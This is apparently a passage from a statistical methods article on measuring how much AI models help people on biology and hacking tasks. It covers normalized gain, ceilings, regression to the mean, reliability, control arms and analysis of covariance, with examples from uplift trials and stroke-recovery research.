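Success rates on the individual tasks were higher, and the group with AI did better on four of the five:

| Task | Internet only | With AI | g | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 0.19 | 1.05 |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 0.30 | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | −0.03 | 0.85 |
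| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 0.07 | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 0.04 | 1.58 |

None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. Still, the table shows how the floor affects the two measures. The uplift ratio was highest for measuring RNA, where the AI group had three more successes than the control group. Normalized gain was highest for growing cells, where the AI group had 11 more. The task the AI appears to have helped with most therefore depends on the measure.

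*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, says that the chance of completing all the core tasks is the product of the chances for each task. That is true only if the chance for each task is calculated among people who succeeded at the others. Multiplying the control group's overall success rates for the three core tasks gives 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three. For the AI group, the product is 2.0%, but the actual rate was 5.2%. People who succeeded at one task were often the same people who succeeded at the next, and some tasks became available only after success at an earlier one. Researchers therefore can't reliably estimate uplift for a whole project by testing each step on different people and multiplying the results.

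Hong and colleagues recovered more information by dividing four of the tasks into smaller steps. The AI group had the higher success rate at 21 of the 22 points they checked, the exception being the final step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17 steps.) A statistical model put the probability that people with AI tended to get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average, which a final completion rate would not show.

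This is better evidence of a benefit than the nine completions, but it is weaker than 21 wins out of 22 might suggest. Anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so an early lead can carry through to every later step. Some early steps were also very modest, such as reporting that one had started. The AI may have helped people get started without helping much with the hardest work.

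After seeing how few people finished, the researchers added an analysis that combined all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A moderate benefit seems more likely than none, but the trial can't rule out either. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, so its results provide little evidence about how helpful the much stronger models of late 2026 would be.

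### Finding the right difficulty

A pilot study can show whether a task is too easy or too hard, but a very small one may mislead. Suppose one of the ten people in a pilot's control arm succeeds. This result has a 36% chance if the true success rate is 6.6%, as in the laboratory trial, and a 29% chance if it is 18.8%, as the researchers had planned for, so it does little to distinguish the two rates. With 60 people, the difference would be much clearer, because we would expect about four successes at the lower rate and 11 at the higher one.

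Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilots for this reason, though these would be expensive. Their trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for over a year, according to METR. A pilot should also include people with AI, because a task with a suitable success rate in the control arm can still be at the ceiling in the AI arm. The pilot's results may also soon be out of date. Four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial, and a task that is too hard for people with one model may be too easy with its successor.

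Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that researchers can find an ideal task without an immense amount of piloting. They suggest taking a task that fits the threat and making it harder, for example by limiting the time or mislabelling some samples. That could lower a high success rate in the control arm, but the added obstacles may test a different ability, since an AI that is good at spotting a mislabelled sample isn't necessarily good at teaching someone the procedure.

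### Giving credit for partial progress

Partial credit makes a hard task more informative because it distinguishes people who get halfway from people who never start. But g depends on how researchers award that credit. In the five-step project, AI raises success at each step from 50% to 75%. If people can attempt every step even after failing an earlier one, their average scores are 50% and 75%, and g is 0.50. If they have to stop at the first failure and get a fifth of the marks for each step they completed, the averages are 19% and 46%, and g is 0.33. If only a finished project counts, g is 0.21.

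The Los Alamos report recommends the first design, with separate segments that everyone attempts. To let people continue after a failure, the researchers would have to give them a correct version of what they had failed to make. This design shows where the AI helps, even when few people could finish the whole task. But it overstates what people could achieve outside the trial, where nobody would replace a failed step for them. Researchers should therefore report the rate of full completion next to the partial scores.

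Giving each step equal marks is also hard to justify. Starting a task shouldn't count as much as finishing its hardest part if the hardest part is what stops most people. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by using a model that relies only on the order of the steps, not the distance between them. This is more defensible than assigning percentages, but it produces an odds ratio rather than the score needed to calculate g.

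### Estimating each question's limits

Item response models can help to identify both faulty questions and ceilings. A version with four parameters for each question is:

chance of a correct answer = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger people from weaker ones. The lower limit c is the chance that someone with very little ability gets the marks, often by guessing. The upper limit d is the chance that someone with unlimited ability gets them, which should be close to 1 for a good question. The average of d over all the questions estimates the attainable maximum for the test.

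Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this model to look for wrong official answers in seven AI benchmarks. They collected the answers of 114 AI models to about 21,000 questions. For each question, they compared how well the data fitted an upper limit of 1 and an upper limit of 0. If stronger models were less likely to give the official answer, the limit of 0 fitted better and the answer was suspect. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% of those with a clear answer had a wrong official answer. An AI model made these judgements by weighing the opinions of several others, so the figure could be too high if the models share the same mistakes.

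A low d can also mean that a question is too hard for everyone who tried it, so experts would still have to check the suspicious questions by hand. *Beyond Accuracy* used a simpler version of the same approach, which any trial could copy. It rechecked every question that at most one of the AI models had answered correctly, which is how it found the two errors in the statistics exam.

Uplift trials rarely have enough participants to estimate four parameters for each question. Researchers could estimate them from AI models' answers instead, but a question that is hard for a model may not be hard for a person. With enough data, researchers could report the change in θ, which has no upper limit, and wouldn't need g. They would still need a well-chosen test, because if someone answers every question correctly, researchers can tell only that the person's ability is high, not how high. Land and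 Bikel similarly had to drop 8% of their questions because nearly all the models gave the same answer, which made those questions useless for comparing the models.

### Harder versions of the test

Another solution to a ceiling is a harder test on the same subject. Researchers can include some of the same questions in both tests to work out how much harder the second one is. Without these shared questions, they can't compare values of g from the two tests. Suppose an assistant adds 2 to the log-odds of success, and novices alone score 60% on the easier test and 17% on the harder one. With the assistant, they score 92% and 60%, so g is 0.79 on the easier test and 0.52 on the harder one, even though the boost in log-odds is the same.

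For laboratory work, it is much harder to create a second task that differs only in difficulty. It is more practical to include several tasks of widely varying difficulty, as Hong and colleagues did. Success rates in their control arm ranged from 7% to 78%. The easier tasks can then show the effect of a weak assistant, and the harder ones leave room to measure a strong one.

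## Averaging, measurement error and regression to the mean

Even with a test of the right difficulty, group gain and mean individual gain can differ greatly. Suppose a trial has one novice, who goes from 20% to 60% with an AI, and one expert, who drops from 90% to 85%. Their individual gains are 0.5 and −0.5, so the mean individual gain is 0. But their average score rises from 55% to 72.5%, so the group gain is 0.39.

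### Why the two averages differ

Group gain is also an average of people's individual gains, but it gives more weight to people with more room to improve. If x is a person's starting score as a fraction of the maximum, then:

group gain = sum of (1 − x) × g / sum of (1 − x)

Group gain is the number of points the group gained divided by the number it could have gained, so a novice who starts 80 points below the maximum counts eight times as much as an expert who starts 10 points below it. Mean individual gain counts everyone equally, including people who started close to the maximum.

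A little algebra shows when the difference matters:

mean individual gain − group gain = covariance of g and x / (1 − average x)

The covariance is positive if people who start higher tend to have a higher g, and negative if they tend to have a lower g. If the covariance is zero, the two averages are equal.

According to Nissen and colleagues, both Hake and Bao say the group gain and the mean individual gain are within 5% of each other in almost all cases. But in Bao's own example, a physics class of 105 students at Ohio State University, the group gain was 0.435 and the mean individual gain was 0.364, which is 16% lower. Quite a few students with medium or high pre-test scores did not improve or got worse, while many of those who started lower improved a lot.

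Bao also simulated classes of 100 students whose average rose from 39% to 59%. The group gain was always about 0.33, but the mean individual gain depended on who had improved:

| Change in scores | Post-test spread divided by pre-test spread | Mean individual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shift: everyone gains the same number of points | 1.00 | 0.355 |
| Expansion: students who start higher gain more points | 1.50 | 0.391 |
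| Mild contraction: students who start higher gain somewhat fewer points | 0.67 | 0.330 |
| Strong contraction: students who start higher gain far fewer points | 0.30 | 0.306 |
| Abnormal shift: students above and below the average swap sides | 1.00 | 0.269 |

The two averages agree under mild contraction because all students then have nearly the same g. If every student gains a third of their room to improve, as in the learning-rate model with the same share for everyone, the differences between their scores shrink by a third, to 0.67 of their original size.

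Bao suggested using the difference between the mean individual gain and the group gain to find out how a class had changed. A lower mean individual gain suggests that students who started low gained more points. In an AI trial, it could mean that novices copied good answers from the AI while experts gained little or were misled. Measurement error can also produce a difference with the same sign, so researchers need to know how noisy the test is before they interpret the difference.

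### When one person dominates the average

An individual's g can't be higher than 1, but it has no lower limit. Someone who gets 29 of 30 questions right and then 26 has a g of −3, because there was only one question left to gain. Suppose 20 other people each go from 10 correct answers to 20, for a g of 0.5. Adding the person with −3 lowers the mean individual gain to 0.33, but the group gain only falls to 0.49.

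Marx and Cummings (2007), in *Normalized change*, proposed a repair. If a person's score rises, they divide the gain by the largest possible gain, as Hake did. If it falls, they divide the loss by the largest possible loss:

c = (post-test − pre-test) / (maximum − pre-test) if the score rises

c = (post-test − pre-test) / pre-test if the score falls

This normalized change, c, runs from −1 to 1. The person who fell from 29 correct answers to 26 has a c of −0.10, compared with a g of −3. Someone who falls from 100% to 95%, whose g is undefined, has a c of −0.05. The second line is the rule Sheps suggested for harmful influences, applied to one person at a time. Marx and Cummings recommend reporting the average of everyone's c.

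People who score 100% on both tests still need a special rule. Bao's version sets c to 1 for them, the highest possible value, even though their scores didn't change. Nissen and colleagues add that c depends on the test's scale just as g does, so it doesn't help with comparisons between tests.

A more serious problem is that c treats gains and losses of the same size differently. From a starting score of 90%, a rise of 5 points gives a c of 0.50, but a fall of 5 points gives only −0.06. Suppose an AI has no effect on a group of experts who start at 90%, but chance raises half of their scores by 5 points and lowers the other half by 5. Their average c is 0.22, so the AI seems to help. Novices who start at 10% and have the same chance changes average −0.22, so the AI seems to hurt them. The average g is 0 for both groups. Normalized change therefore avoids extreme negative values but introduces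 a bias, which is largest near the ends of the scale, where novices and experts often score.

### A gain when nothing has changed

Both g and c can also be wrong because of how researchers choose participants. People who score unusually low or high on one noisy test tend to score closer to the average on the next. This regression to the mean happens even if nobody has learned anything.

Suppose a large group averages 40% on a test with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is error. The group then takes an equally hard second test, with no AI and no teaching in between. A standard formula predicts a person's second score from the first:

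expected second score = group average + reliability × (first score − group average)

Someone who scored 25% the first time should average 40 + 0.7 × (25 − 40) = 29.5% the second time. Someone who scored 70% should average 40 + 0.7 × (70 − 40) = 61%. So:

g for the person who scored 25% = (29.5 − 25) / 75 = 0.06

g for the person who scored 70% = (61 − 70) / 30 = −0.30

Some people who score 25% on the first test were unlucky and have a higher real level, while others were lucky and have a lower one. Most people tested have a real level above 25%, so the unlucky outnumber the lucky at that score. Luck averages out on the second test, so these people's average score tends to rise even if nobody has improved. Among people who first scored 70%, more were lucky than unlucky, so their average tends to fall.

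Across the whole group, the gains and losses cancel and the average stays at 40%, so the group gain is 0. But a trial meant for novices might accept only people with low scores. If first scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, about a quarter of people score below 30%, and they average 21%. On the second test they would average 26.7% without any help, which gives a g of 0.07. Calculating group gain doesn't fix this, because the error is in the selected group's average starting score.

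The artificial gain adds to any real one. An AI that closed 10% of these people's true gap would raise their average from 26.7% to 34%. A researcher who used the screening score of 21% as the pre-test would report a g of 0.16, more than 50% above the true value of 0.10.

If the researcher also recruited "experts" who scored above 50%, their average would drop from 59% to 53.3%. The change is the same 5.7 points, but the experts had only 41 points of room to improve, so their g would be −0.14. The trial would seem to show that AI helps novices and harms experts, even though the AI had no effect.

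*Computerized Cognitive Training by Healthy Older and Younger Adults* (2021) found that people with higher starting scores improved less, in both age groups and under both kinds of training. Some with the highest starting scores got worse. The researchers thought that floor and ceiling effects might explain part of this pattern, and regression to the mean another part.

The formula for regression to the mean uses the average of the group that the researchers selected from, so a low scorer from a pool of strong biologists should rise more than someone with the same score from a pool of beginners. If a trial recruits people because they have never studied biology, and tests them only after recruiting them, it has not selected them for scores that were low by chance, so its average starting score needs no correction.

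### Error in the denominator

Even without selection, luck affects an individual's g much more near the top of the scale. Imagine a 30-question test on which each person has a fixed chance of answering any question correctly. The difference between scores on two such tests has a standard deviation of about 10 points for someone whose chance is 20%, and about 8 points for someone whose chance is 90%. But after dividing by the room left to improve, the error in g is about 0.13 for the first person and 0.77 for the second.

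The second person's g is therefore about six times as uncertain, although their scores are more precise. A trial would need about two such novices or 60 such experts to reduce the error in the average g to 0.1, even if ability did not vary within either group. About one expert in 24 would also get a perfect pre-test score by luck, so their g would be undefined.

Errors in the post-test average out over many people because the post-test score appears only in the numerator, but the pre-test score is also in the denominator, so its errors don't average out in the same way. Suppose an AI closes 40% of the gap for people whose true starting score is 80%, which takes them to 88%. Half of them are unlucky on the pre-test and score 72%, and half are lucky and score 88%. The unlucky ones seem to gain 16 of 28 possible points, for a g of 0.57, and the lucky ones seem to gain nothing. The mean individual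 gain is therefore 0.29, below the true 0.40. The average pre-test score is still 80%, so the group gain, which is calculated from average scores, is 0.40.

People who start at 20% would rise to 52% with the same AI. If the pre-test error is again 8 points in either direction, their individual gains are 0.45 and 0.33, for a mean of 0.39. The bias has almost vanished because 8 points is a small part of their room to improve. In general, it is roughly:

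bias in mean individual gain ≈ −(1 − g) × (size of the pre-test error / room left to improve)²

Here g is the true gain, and the size of the error is its standard deviation. The bias grows with the square of the error, so a test with twice the error has about four times the bias.

Navarrete and colleagues proved more generally that measurement error biases the mean individual gain downward but leaves the group gain unbiased in large samples. They assume the learning-rate model, and that errors average zero and are independent of people's true scores and of one another. In their simulations the bias was only about 0.004 on a true gain of 0.40 at a reliability of 0.7. So small a bias is reassuring for an ordinary physics class, but it doesn't carry over to experts who start near the top.

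Navarrete and colleagues object to Bao's interpretation of the difference between the two averages because measurement error alone can push the mean individual gain below the group gain, regardless of what the students have learned. They are right about the direction of the bias, but the difference in Bao's class was 0.071, nearly 18 times the bias in their simulation. Measurement error probably explains only part of that difference, unless many of Bao's students started near the maximum score.

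If people in an AI trial copy the AI's answers, the learning-rate model is wrong, but measurement errors that average zero still cancel out of the group's average scores. Group gain then accurately describes the change in those averages, but it no longer estimates the average share of the gap that each person closed.

The assumption that errors average zero is harder to do without. It fails for people selected for low scores, because they have had more bad luck than good. Navarrete and colleagues also acknowledge a difficulty near the ends of the scale. Someone who knows everything can only lose points by accident, and a score can't fall below zero to balance the lucky guesses of someone who knows nothing.

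### A warning from stroke rehabilitation

Medical researchers have argued about these problems for years in connection with the proportional recovery rule. The rule applies to people who have had a stroke, and it predicts that most of them will regain about 70% of the function they lost. Researchers usually test it with the Fugl-Meyer scale, which scores arm movement from 0 to 66. The formula in *Predictive value of motor-evoked potentials for upper limb functional outcomes* (2025) is:

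proportional recovery = (score at 90 days − starting score) / (66 − starting score)

This is the same as a person's normalized gain, so under the rule, g is about 0.7 for nearly everyone, however severe the stroke.

Evidence for it seemed extremely strong. *Recovery after stroke* (Hope, Friston and colleagues, 2018) lists five studies from 2015 onward, with over 500 patients in several countries. The proportion was about the same regardless of age, type of stroke or amount of therapy. Other studies found similar patterns for language and attention, and in rats. Starting scores often explained 80% to 90% of the variation in recovery, and in one study 94%. If that were right, therapy could be making very little difference to most patients.

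Hope and colleagues argued that the studies' statistics exaggerated the evidence. The studies correlated patients' starting scores with their recovery, but recovery is the final score minus the starting score, so the starting score is in both quantities. If a test has zero reliability, so that starting and final scores are unrelated random numbers with the same spread, regression to the mean alone produces a correlation of −0.71 between starting score and "recovery".

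Real starting and final scores are related, so this example alone is not very damaging. A ceiling creates a more realistic problem. Hope and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients with starting scores spread evenly from 0 to 65. Every patient recovered 33 points, but scores were capped at 66. Apart from the cap, recovery was a constant number of points, not a constant share, but its correlation with the starting score was −0.90. When the researchers shuffled the final scores randomly among patients, the correlation was still −0.88.

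The group gain in that simulation is about 0.75, close to the famous 70%. An AI trial could mislead in the same way. Suppose an assistant adds 50 points to everyone's score, up to a maximum of 100%, and starting scores are spread evenly over the whole scale. The group gain is again 0.75, but g is 0.5 for someone who starts at 0% and 0.83 for someone who starts at 40%. The AI could still seem to fix three quarters of everyone's mistakes, because the group gain is 0.75 and people who start lower gain more points.

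Hawe, Scott and Dukelow (2018) made a similar criticism in *Taking Proportional Out of Stroke Recovery*. They simulated patients whose recovery was random, except that no one could get worse or score above 66. Some simulated patients recovered almost everything they had lost and others almost nothing. Yet a line fitted to the results had a slope of 0.5, which looks like a rule that patients recover half of what they lost.

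The studies of real patients had also set aside "non-fitters", who recovered much less than the rule predicted. Lohse, Hawe and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical considerations for drawing conclusions about recovery*, pooled data on 373 patients. The slope was 0.42 for all of them and 0.77 for the 254 left after the non-fitters were excluded. The researchers then applied the same kind of sorting to simulated patients whose recovery was random. It still produced "fitters" and "non-fitters", and the slope for the fitters averaged about 0.78. Sorting patients this way could therefore quite easily produce a slope of 0.77 even if their recovery were random.

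Excluding people from an AI trial after seeing their results is risky because it can inflate the average gain. If individual gains are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average is 0.5. Dropping the third of participants with the lowest gains, perhaps because they didn't engage with the tool, raises it to about 0.67.

### The defenders' reply

Supporters of the rule accept some of these points but think the critics went too far. Chong, Wang and Stinear (2023), in *Proportional Recovery After Stroke*, argue that having the same score on both sides of a correlation is not an error in itself. We could just as well start with recovery and define the final score as the starting score plus recovery. The correlation between starting and final scores would then have the starting score on both sides, yet nobody objects to that correlation.

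They also point out that recovery in the simulations wasn't really random, because patients couldn't recover more than they had lost. Without this ceiling, the pattern disappears. They consider the ceiling realistic, since people rarely end up with better movement than they had before the stroke.

Chong and colleagues accept that shared measurement error can strengthen the correlation. When they simulated recovery that had no real relationship with the starting score, adding errors with half the range of the true scores produced a correlation of about −0.2, and errors with the full range produced about −0.5. Most real tests are much more accurate than that, so Chong and colleagues expect the problem to be small. They conclude that proportional recovery is valid but "not particularly groundbreaking".

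Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, tested the rule on three sets of patient data, excluding patients the original studies had classed as non-recoverers. Two unrelated lists of scores with the same spread can produce a correlation of −0.71 between starting score and change, because the starting score is part of both. This shared term can't make final scores less variable than starting scores, but in the real data the variance of the final scores was 39%, 13% and 7% of the variance of the starting scores. Something else must have brought the patients' scores closer together.

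A ceiling could also have caused that, so Goldsmith and colleagues compared how well different models predicted the final scores of patients whose data they had held back. The proportional rule predicted better than constant recovery with a ceiling in all three datasets, and it did about as well as more flexible models or slightly better. They also rejected random recovery for one dataset, because the real patients fell into two much clearer groups than the simulated patients did.

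This is good evidence against the critics' two simplest alternatives, and Hope and colleagues had never said the rule was wrong. But the rule explained only 35% to 56% of the variation in final scores. The figures of 80% or more were for variation in recovery, which is easier to predict from the starting score because it is calculated from that score. Goldsmith and colleagues also discuss a later study in which more than half of all patients reached the top of the scale. They think a model with a ceiling may fit those data better, and agree that the scale can't distinguish well between patients with mild problems.

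*Enhancing upper limb motor recovery prediction after acute stroke* (2026) still used the rule as the benchmark for a new prediction model, although 12 of the study's 40 patients were non-recoverers. *Predictive value of motor-evoked potentials* states that dividing by the room left to improve "accounts for the ceiling effect". The division adjusts for patients having different amounts of room on the scale, but it can't account for improvements that were too large for the scale to record.

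The best argument for the stroke rule is that a patient's earlier ability sets a natural limit on recovery. This argument is weaker for AI, because the maximum score on a biology test often depends only on where its writers stopped adding harder questions. So if a trial found the same g for novices and experts, researchers should check how many people reached the maximum score before concluding that the AI fixes a constant share of mistakes.

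### Screening with one test and measuring with another

The simplest way to avoid regression to the mean is to use one test to choose participants and a different one as the pre-test. In the earlier example, the people who scored below 30% on the screening test averaged 21%. They would average 26.7% on a new pre-test and again on a later test without AI. The artificial gain happens between the screening and the pre-test, so it isn't included in the measured gain.

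The two tests need different questions, because someone who misreads a question once may misread it again. The researchers must also keep everyone they selected, because dropping people who do too well on the new pre-test would select for bad luck a second time.

### Taking two pre-tests

Averaging two pre-tests reduces the error in each person's starting score. If each has a reliability of 0.7, the reliability of their average is:

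2 × 0.7 / (1 + 0.7) = 0.82

Someone who averages 70% on two pre-tests would be expected to score 64.7% the next time, instead of the 61% expected after one pre-test, so the false g shrinks from −0.30 to −0.18. A third or fourth pre-test would shrink it further, but by less than the second did.

Researchers who want to compare people at different levels can get more from the two tests by using the first to sort people into novices and experts and the second as the starting score for g. Luck on the first test then doesn't affect the measured gain. The correlation between the two tests also gives an estimate of reliability, and a rise in the average score from the first test to the second shows how much people improve just from practice.

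*Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* (2025), an article about trials of pain treatments, also recommends repeated measurements before treatment, because patients often join a trial when their pain is unusually bad. Another suggestion is a crossover trial, in which everyone gets both the treatment and the control condition in separate periods. Crossover designs are less suitable for many AI trials, because people who learn how to do a task with the AI will still know how when they try it without the AI.

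Two pre-tests are practical for a half-hour quiz but not for a lot of laboratory work. The harmless procedure in the Los Alamos pilot took three days, and anyone who had attempted it twice beforehand would no longer be a novice. A trial like that could use a short written test and a few basic bench exercises to describe people's starting skill, but not to calculate a gain.

### Calculating gain for groups

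Researchers who report g should generally calculate it from group averages. This makes g less sensitive to measurement error, includes people with perfect pre-test scores, and prevents one expert's unusually low score from dominating the result. When researchers report g by starting level, they should group people using a different test from the one in the formula.

Individual gains are much less reliable than the scores that produce them. If the pre-test and post-test have the same spread and the same reliability, the reliability of the raw gain is:

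(reliability − correlation between the tests) / (1 − correlation between the tests)

If each score has a reliability of 0.7 and the two scores have a correlation of 0.6, the reliability of the raw gain is only 0.25. Three quarters of the variation in people's raw gains would be error, and g can be even less reliable because it divides the gain by the room for improvement, which is also measured with error. The participants who appeared to benefit most from an AI would then mostly be those who were lucky. Nissen and colleagues quote a 1970 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Lita Furby, who thought that researchers asking about gain scores would usually be "better advised to frame their questions in other ways".

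One alternative is analysis of covariance, which compares post-test scores after adjusting for pre-test scores. Lohse and colleagues explain that using raw gains means assuming each extra point on the pre-test leads to one extra point on the post-test. Analysis of covariance estimates that relationship from the data, so it allows for regression to the mean.

The difference matters even after random assignment, because one group may start lower by chance. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* makes this point about a trial of acupuncture, and it applies equally to AI. Suppose the AI group averages 37% on the pre-test and the control group 40%, the reliability is 0.7, and the AI has no effect. The AI group should then average 37.9% on the post-test and the control group 40%. The AI looks slightly helpful on raw gains, by 0.9 points, and harmful on post-test scores,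 by 2.1 points, while the adjusted difference is zero.

### Reporting reliability for the people in the trial

A report of g should include the test's reliability, since readers can't otherwise judge how much of a gain or loss might be luck. The reliability should be estimated from people like those in the trial, because it depends on how much the people tested differ. The same test can have high reliability for the general public and low reliability for a group of similar novices.

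In the earlier example, scores had a standard deviation of 15 points and a reliability of 0.7, so the error had a standard deviation of about 8 points. If the true scores of the novices in a trial have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the same error lowers the reliability to 0.27. The pre-test would then be nearly useless for telling stronger novices from weaker ones, even if it works well for telling novices from experts.

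For written plans, reliability also depends on the graders. Two experts may give the same plan different marks, and one expert may mark it differently on another day. Researchers can measure this by having several people grade the same plans without knowing who wrote them or whether the writer had an AI. If the graders often differ by 2 points on a 10-point scale, a participant who goes from 7 to 8 has a g of 0.33, but a change of grader could easily have produced that gain.

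## Whether the AI caused the gain

Even on a perfectly reliable test, a rise in scores doesn't show that the AI caused it. If researchers test a single group before and after giving it an AI, g includes the effects of everything that changed between the two tests, not just the AI's.

### What else can raise a score

Practice is the most obvious alternative explanation for a gain. People who take a test twice know the format the second time and may remember some questions. On a hacking or laboratory task, the first attempt can also teach them techniques. Practice may partly explain why some students in the trial of AI "peers" improved at physics after discussing only its history, as may differences between the two versions of the test.

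Participants may also score higher because they have had more time. When they revise their own earlier work with an AI, as in Amazon's trial, the work would probably improve even if the AI contributed nothing. If weeks pass between the tests, people may read, take a course or ask colleagues. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of an eight-week coding study in which everyone improves just by writing code. Tiredness and boredom lower scores on the later test, so g can also be too low.

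If only the post-test allows internet search, g includes the improvement from search as well as from the AI. Suppose someone scores 30% from memory, 50% with a search engine, and 60% with a search engine and an AI. Comparing the first score with the last gives a g of 0.43. But the AI added only 10 of the 50 points still available after search, which is a g of 0.20.

The two tests may also differ in difficulty. If people average 30% on form A and 50% on form B, a group that takes A first will have a g of about 0.29 even if nobody learns anything. If half the participants take B first, the average is 40% on both occasions, and the group gain is 0. Calculating g for each half and averaging the two results gives −0.06 rather than the correct 0, because a 20-point fall from 50% is a larger share of the room left to improve than a 20-point rise from 30%.

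Dropout can raise g even if researchers include only people who took both tests. Imagine ten people who all start at 30%. With an AI, six of them rise to 60% and four don't improve, so the group gain is 0.26. If two of the four get frustrated and leave before the post-test, the group gain among the remaining eight is 0.32.

### Meta's hacking trial

Meta's 2024 trial shows how hard it is to interpret a result from one group. According to *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, 62 employees spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with a search engine and Llama 3 405B, the largest Llama 3 model. Half of them were experts in offensive security. The rest, called "novices" in the paper, were technical staff without that expertise.

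Everyone worked first without the model, then with it. The researchers randomized only the order of the two challenges, so a difference in difficulty should roughly cancel out, but the effect of having already spent an hour hacking does not.

Each challenge had four phases, so the 31 novices could complete at most 124 phases in each hour. They completed 32 without the model and 39 with it, which is a 22% increase and a g of 0.08. Experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts), and no novice completed all four phases in either hour.

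*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main paper on the models, describes the result as "insignificant uplift" compared with having the internet alone. The trial doesn't show how the novices would have done in a second hour without the model, so the result doesn't establish that the model barely helped. If practice alone would have raised their total from 32 phases to 42, the model lowered the total by three phases, but if tiredness would have cut it to 27, the model raised it by 12.

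Meta's researchers acknowledged most of these problems. Participants might have used techniques from the first hour in the second, and they had a break of only five to ten minutes, so they were already warmed up. Some may have rushed at the end because their session had run into other meetings. One participant worked more slowly because he or she let the model finish its long answers in case the observers wanted the complete output. An outage also forced seven experts to do the second hour on a later day. The researchers concluded that they couldn't tell whether the differences came from the model, chance or some bias in the design.

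Of the 85 people whom Meta scheduled for a session, 23 did not complete both hours. Some may never have turned up, which would matter less than if they had left because they were doing badly. The participants' own impressions also don't establish whether the AI caused the gain. Of the 31 novices, 22 said they learned faster or more efficiently with the model, but people's opinions of it were very weakly related to how much time they saved.

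A group that spent both hours without the model would have helped a lot. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a more recent study of penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a computer system), gave 40 participants eight hours each on the same task and let only one group use an AI coding agent. Nobody in that group had first practiced the task without AI.

Comparing separate groups is fair only if the groups are alike to begin with, and random assignment is the best way to achieve this. Researchers can also compare groups when they can't calculate g. In *Beyond Automation*, for example, participants could report as many security problems as they found, so there was no maximum score to put in the formula.

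### What a control arm changes

In a randomized trial, the control arm gets the same practice, time, search engine and test forms as the AI arm. Suppose both arms average 30% on the pre-test. On the post-test, the control arm averages 44% and the AI arm averages 65%. We can now calculate three different shares:

naive g = (65 − 30) / (100 − 30) = 0.50

difference in g = 0.50 − (44 − 30) / (100 − 30) = 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30

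share of the control arm's remaining gap = (65 − 44) / (100 − 44) = 0.375

A trial without a control arm would yield the naive g of 0.50. This value correctly measures how much the AI arm improved, but it includes the 14 points that people gained without AI.

The difference of 0.30 excludes those points. It is the 21-point difference between the arms divided by the 70-point gap at the pre-test, so the AI closed 30% of that gap in addition to the 20% that people closed anyway.

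The last figure, 0.375, is the same 21 points divided by the 56 that the control arm had left to gain. The AI closed three eighths of the gap that remained after practice, time and search. This is the closest of the three figures to uplift. It's also the same calculation as Sheps's relative difference, with the control arm's post-test score as the starting point.

The two adjusted figures can differ widely when the control arm improves a lot. If the control arm had reached 86% and the AI arm 93%, the naive g would be 0.90 and the difference in g only 0.10. But the AI would have halved the errors remaining in the control arm, so the share of the remaining gap would be 0.50. A report should therefore state which gap it used.

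The naive g can be positive even when people would have done better without the AI. If the AI arm reached 65% but the control arm reached 70%, the naive g would still be 0.50.

The calculation of 0.375 doesn't use the pre-test score. If researchers assign enough people at random, the arms will start at about the same level, so researchers need only the post-test scores. A pre-test is still useful because it makes the estimate more precise and shows whether the AI helps some people more than others.

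### Using the pre-test in a randomized trial

Researchers can compare the arms' raw gains, their normalized gains, or their post-test scores adjusted by analysis of covariance, which is a form of regression. Vickers and Altman (2001), in *Analysing controlled trials with baseline and follow up measurements*, write it as:

post-test = constant + a × pre-test + b × group

Group is 1 for people in the treatment arm and 0 for people in the control arm. The data determine a, which is how many extra points on the post-test go with one extra point on the pre-test. The treatment effect is b, the expected difference in post-test scores between two people with the same pre-test score in different arms.

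Vickers and Altman illustrate this with a trial of acupuncture for shoulder pain, in which 52 patients rated their pain and function on a 100-point scale where higher was better. The constant was 24, a was 0.71 and b was 12.7. A patient who started at 50 would be expected to finish at 59.5 with sham acupuncture and 72.2 with real acupuncture.

This approach follows Cronbach and Furby's 1970 advice to avoid questions about gain scores, since it asks only how people who started at the same level differ at the end. *What Is the Numerical Nature of Pain Relief?* adds a practical reason to look at final scores, which is that patients have to live with the pain they have left rather than the change in it. Similarly, the danger from an AI depends on what people can do with it rather than how much they improved.

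Analysis of covariance is usually more precise than comparing raw gains or post-test scores alone, because it adjusts for the pre-test only as far as it predicts the post-test. A raw gain subtracts the whole pre-test score, including the part that was luck. If the pre-test predicts the post-test poorly, subtracting it adds more noise than it removes. Comparing post-test scores alone ignores the pre-test.

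If scores are equally spread on both tests and r is the correlation between them, the number of participants needed, relative to a comparison of post-test scores alone, is:

raw gains: 2 × (1 − r)

analysis of covariance: 1 − r²

Vickers and Altman calculate that if baseline and final scores have a correlation of 0.6, a trial that needs 85 patients to compare final scores would need 68 to compare raw gains and 54 with analysis of covariance. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* reports that most such correlations for patients' own ratings are between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.5, analysis of covariance needs a quarter fewer patients than a comparison of final scores, while a comparison of raw gains needs just as many. That reduction is worthwhile in uplift trials, where each participant can be expensive.

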